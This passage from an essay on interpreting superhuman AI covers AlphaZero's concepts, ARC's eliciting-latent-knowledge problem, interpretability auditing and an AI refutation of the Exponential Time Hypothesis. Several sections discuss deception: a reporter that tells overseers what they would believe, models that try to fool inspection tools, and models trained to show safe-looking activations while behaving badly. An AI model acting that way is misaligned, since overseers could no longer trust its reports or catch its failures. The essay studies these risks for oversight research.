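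The guarantee is weakest where a system is superhuman, because the theorem requires the two agents to make the same predictions. A grandmaster and AlphaZero agree that a player with an extra queen usually wins, so the theorem might apply to the concept of material. They disagree about positions where AlphaZero retreats its queen and most players would attack, and people have the most to learn from these positions. The theorem allows the agents to disagree about other observations, so it could guarantee that they share a core of concepts but not the rest.

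Researchers may also be unable to find a translation that exists. Othello-GPT's activations determined the colour of every disc, but linear probes for colour did poorly until researchers tried different labels.

*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of this research programme, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from any mathematical description of them. It also criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. The human concepts found in AlphaZero support the general hypothesis, but no one has used them to test whether natural latents are the right mathematical description.

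### The risk of a mismatch

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies what can go wrong when a person and a model describe the world differently. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* presents a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, but the predicted video doesn't show it. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

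One obvious approach is to train a reporter, an additional part of the model that answers people's questions, on cases where people know the answers. Two very different reporters could pass this training, one that translates the model's internal state into human terms and one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads the person, and people would label those cases wrongly in the training data.

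A model can have an ordinary human concept such as tampering without this problem being solved. Training has to connect the word "tampering" to the model's own representation of tampering, rather than to how things look to an observer.

Chess probes face a similar problem, because a probe fitted to Stockfish's score learns to reproduce that score even where AlphaZero's network evaluates the position differently. McGrath and colleagues noticed one such difference by examining the probe's largest errors. Researchers can often find out which evaluation is right by continuing the game, but an overseer has no comparable check if the cameras are the only source of information.

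### Must legibility fall as predictions improve?

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that it must. As a system's predictions approach the best possible, Li writes, "interpretability for a fixed observer must strictly decrease". The argument starts from Landauer's principle in physics, which states that erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. An agent with power $P$ can therefore handle only a limited amount of complexity in a time $\Delta t$:

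$$B \approx \frac{P\,\Delta t}{k_B T \ln 2} .$$

Li measures the complexity of a reasoning step by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A superintelligence able to handle more complex steps could grasp in one step what a person could understand only as a chain of smaller ones. If the step can't be broken down, the person can check that the result works but can never understand why. Li's main example is AlphaGo's move 37.

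The formula does not support this conclusion about people. Li estimates the human brain's power at about 20 watts, which at body temperature allows roughly $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. A Leela network with 100 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, takes up $3.2 \times 10^9$ bits. By this measure, a person could take in the entire network about two trillion times a second. People's real limits must come from something else, such as memory, attention or time, which teaching or better tools might ease.

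The argument also depends on there being strategies that can't be broken down, and Li does not show that move 37 is one. Players can describe what the move gives up and what it gains, although they find it hard to state when the trade is worthwhile. Perfect accuracy also does not always prevent understanding. Chess players know the correct result of every position with a king and pawn against a king, and textbooks explain these endings with a few rules.

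Li also argues that abstract ideas take so little processing that intelligent agents of every size share them. If so, people would stop understanding the details of a superhuman strategy before they stopped understanding its general ideas. AlphaZero's concepts fit that pattern, since people recognise the sacrifice or the gain in space but can't say exactly when it works. But the pattern has other possible explanations, and no one has tested the theory against them.

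*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that complexity doesn't necessarily make a system harder to predict. It notes that people predict much of what gravity does without fully understanding general relativity. But ordinary behaviour is easier to predict than rare failures. Anyone who expected KataGo to judge groups of stones correctly would have been right in almost every normal game but wrong about groups that formed large rings.

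### How other systems differ from game programs

Board games make interpretations unusually easy to test. A researcher who thinks that a feature marks a threat of checkmate can use the rules to determine which positions contain one. No comparable rule determines whether a business plan is honest or a medical recommendation is cautious. Chess and Go players have also been naming concepts for centuries, so researchers know what to look for. A system that designs proteins or plans a company's work may use concepts that no one has defined or collected examples of.

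People can also understand part of AlphaZero without interpreting its network, because they can inspect every line of play its search explores. A system without such a search has to hold more of its superhuman ability in its parameters, which are hard to interpret.

Size also makes the task harder. If a person needed ten minutes to describe and test each of BT4's 491,520 sparse features, the work would take about 41 years at 2,000 hours a year. If the number of features grew in proportion to the network's size, a network 1,000 times larger, which is not unusual for a language model, would take about 41,000 years. Hubinger reports that Olah thinks people could in principle translate a network into readable code with enough effort, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Programs would have to do most of that work, but language models wrote unreliable descriptions of BT4's features.

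Language models have a clear advantage over AlphaZero because they learn from human text and so are likely to represent human concepts. Researchers can find examples of almost any concept by searching for words, and people can ask the models questions. But a system that starts from human data can go beyond it, as AlphaGo did with move 37. A language model rewarded for solving problems could likewise develop methods that appear nowhere in its training text, and its explanations of its own computation may be wrong.

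Training a chess network rewards good predictions of moves and results. How people interpret its activations doesn't affect the reward, so training gives it no incentive to mislead them. That may not hold for a system that represents its overseers and what they will do if they find a problem. According to Hubinger, Olah's hopes for inspecting models before release apply as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the inspection tools.

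Training can make a system misleading even without such an aim. If developers reward a model for having activations that look safe, it may learn to produce them while still behaving badly. Olah and his co-authors warned of this when they proposed giving models feedback on their internal processes. Experiments on AlphaZero and Leela can't measure the risk, because no one trained those networks to satisfy an interpreter.

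### What a learner needs and what an overseer needs

A few readable concepts are enough for someone who wants to learn from a machine. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the AlphaZero study as a demonstration that interpretability could transfer knowledge from AI to people. A grandmaster benefits from learning one useful idea, no matter how much of the network remains uninterpreted, and can discard an idea that turns out to be wrong.

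An overseer needs to find the concept that could cause harm, and may not know in advance what it is. Suppose people can read a share $p$ of a system's concepts, and $k$ of its concepts are dangerous. If the dangerous ones are as readable as the rest and independent of each other, the chance of finding all of them is

$$P(\text{all found}) = p^k .$$

With 1,000 concepts and $p = 0.02$, a learner would have about 20 to study, but an overseer looking for one dangerous concept would have a 98% chance of missing it. Even with $p = 0.9$, the chance of finding all five of five dangerous concepts would be 59%. The real figure could be lower, because unfamiliar concepts may be harder to read and harder to predict.

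The filters that Schut and colleagues used suit a learner, but an overseer would have to go back to the candidate concepts they discarded, because some may be important but hard to teach.

For some purposes, an overseer doesn't need to understand a model fully. A reliable detector of camera tampering would be valuable even if nobody understood the rest of the model. But the detector would have to work in situations unlike those used to build it, and a high average score can hide failures in rare cases.

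Hubinger describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team proposed for testing this ability. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the network's mistakes. The aim is to find problems reliably, without having to "get lucky".

KataGo's weakness illustrates the difference between finding an unknown problem in a network and explaining a known one. Researchers identified the activations that respond to large rings of stones only after an opponent had exposed the weakness. Their work was not a formal audit, so it doesn't show that reading the network would have failed to reveal the problem. Chess would suit a formal audit. One team could train a Leela network to misjudge a particular type of position, and another could try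 to find the error from the activations alone. The second team would also examine some unaltered networks to measure false alarms.

Olah also described "microscope AI", an arrangement in which the learner's standard would be enough for safety. People train a model to make predictions, study what it has learned and then decide what to do themselves. The model never acts, so a concept that nobody understands has no direct effect on the world. The grandmaster experiment worked much like this, because AlphaZero's ideas could influence a player's game only through the player's own judgement. But Hubinger reports that Olah considers microscope AI unlikely to compete with systems that act on their own.

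### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In mathematics, people have recently understood a superhuman result without examining the system that produced it. The result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for $n$ variables can satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a given value. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$.

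OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm handles $n$ variables and $m$ conditions in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)} .$$

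The coefficient of $n$ in the exponent shrinks as $n$ grows. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, it is 1 when $n = 2^{16}$ and 1/2 when $n = 2^{256}$. It eventually falls below any fixed $c$, so the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, written for clarity rather than to give the fastest possible algorithm. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an elementary proof of 18 pages. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that the main ideas were Mazor and Pass's own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

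These simpler proofs show that people can sometimes understand superhuman results, not just check them. However, the mathematicians worked from a written proof and did not need the model's activations, so they made the AI's output legible but not its internal representations. Their proofs explain why the hypothesis is false, but not how the AI found the algorithm or what concepts it used.

Checking a proof is also easier than understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking each step of a difficult proof, but he could not explain the intuition behind it to his adviser. He understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof. His post responds to complaints about the writing in 712 papers that OpenAI had released on October 6. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was famous enough to attract experts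 at once to simplify the result, but many of those papers may wait much longer.

Even when a computer has checked a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people care about. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that a society without enough mathematicians may fail to notice when a formalisation has "smuggled in the wrong question". For instance, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, and a reader has to understand both statements to know that the difference is harmless.

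Mathematics, like board games, has exact rules and checkable results, so this case provides little evidence about subjects where the rules are looser and results are harder to check. A proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. AlphaZero's queen retreat came without one, as would most plans for running a company or treating a patient.
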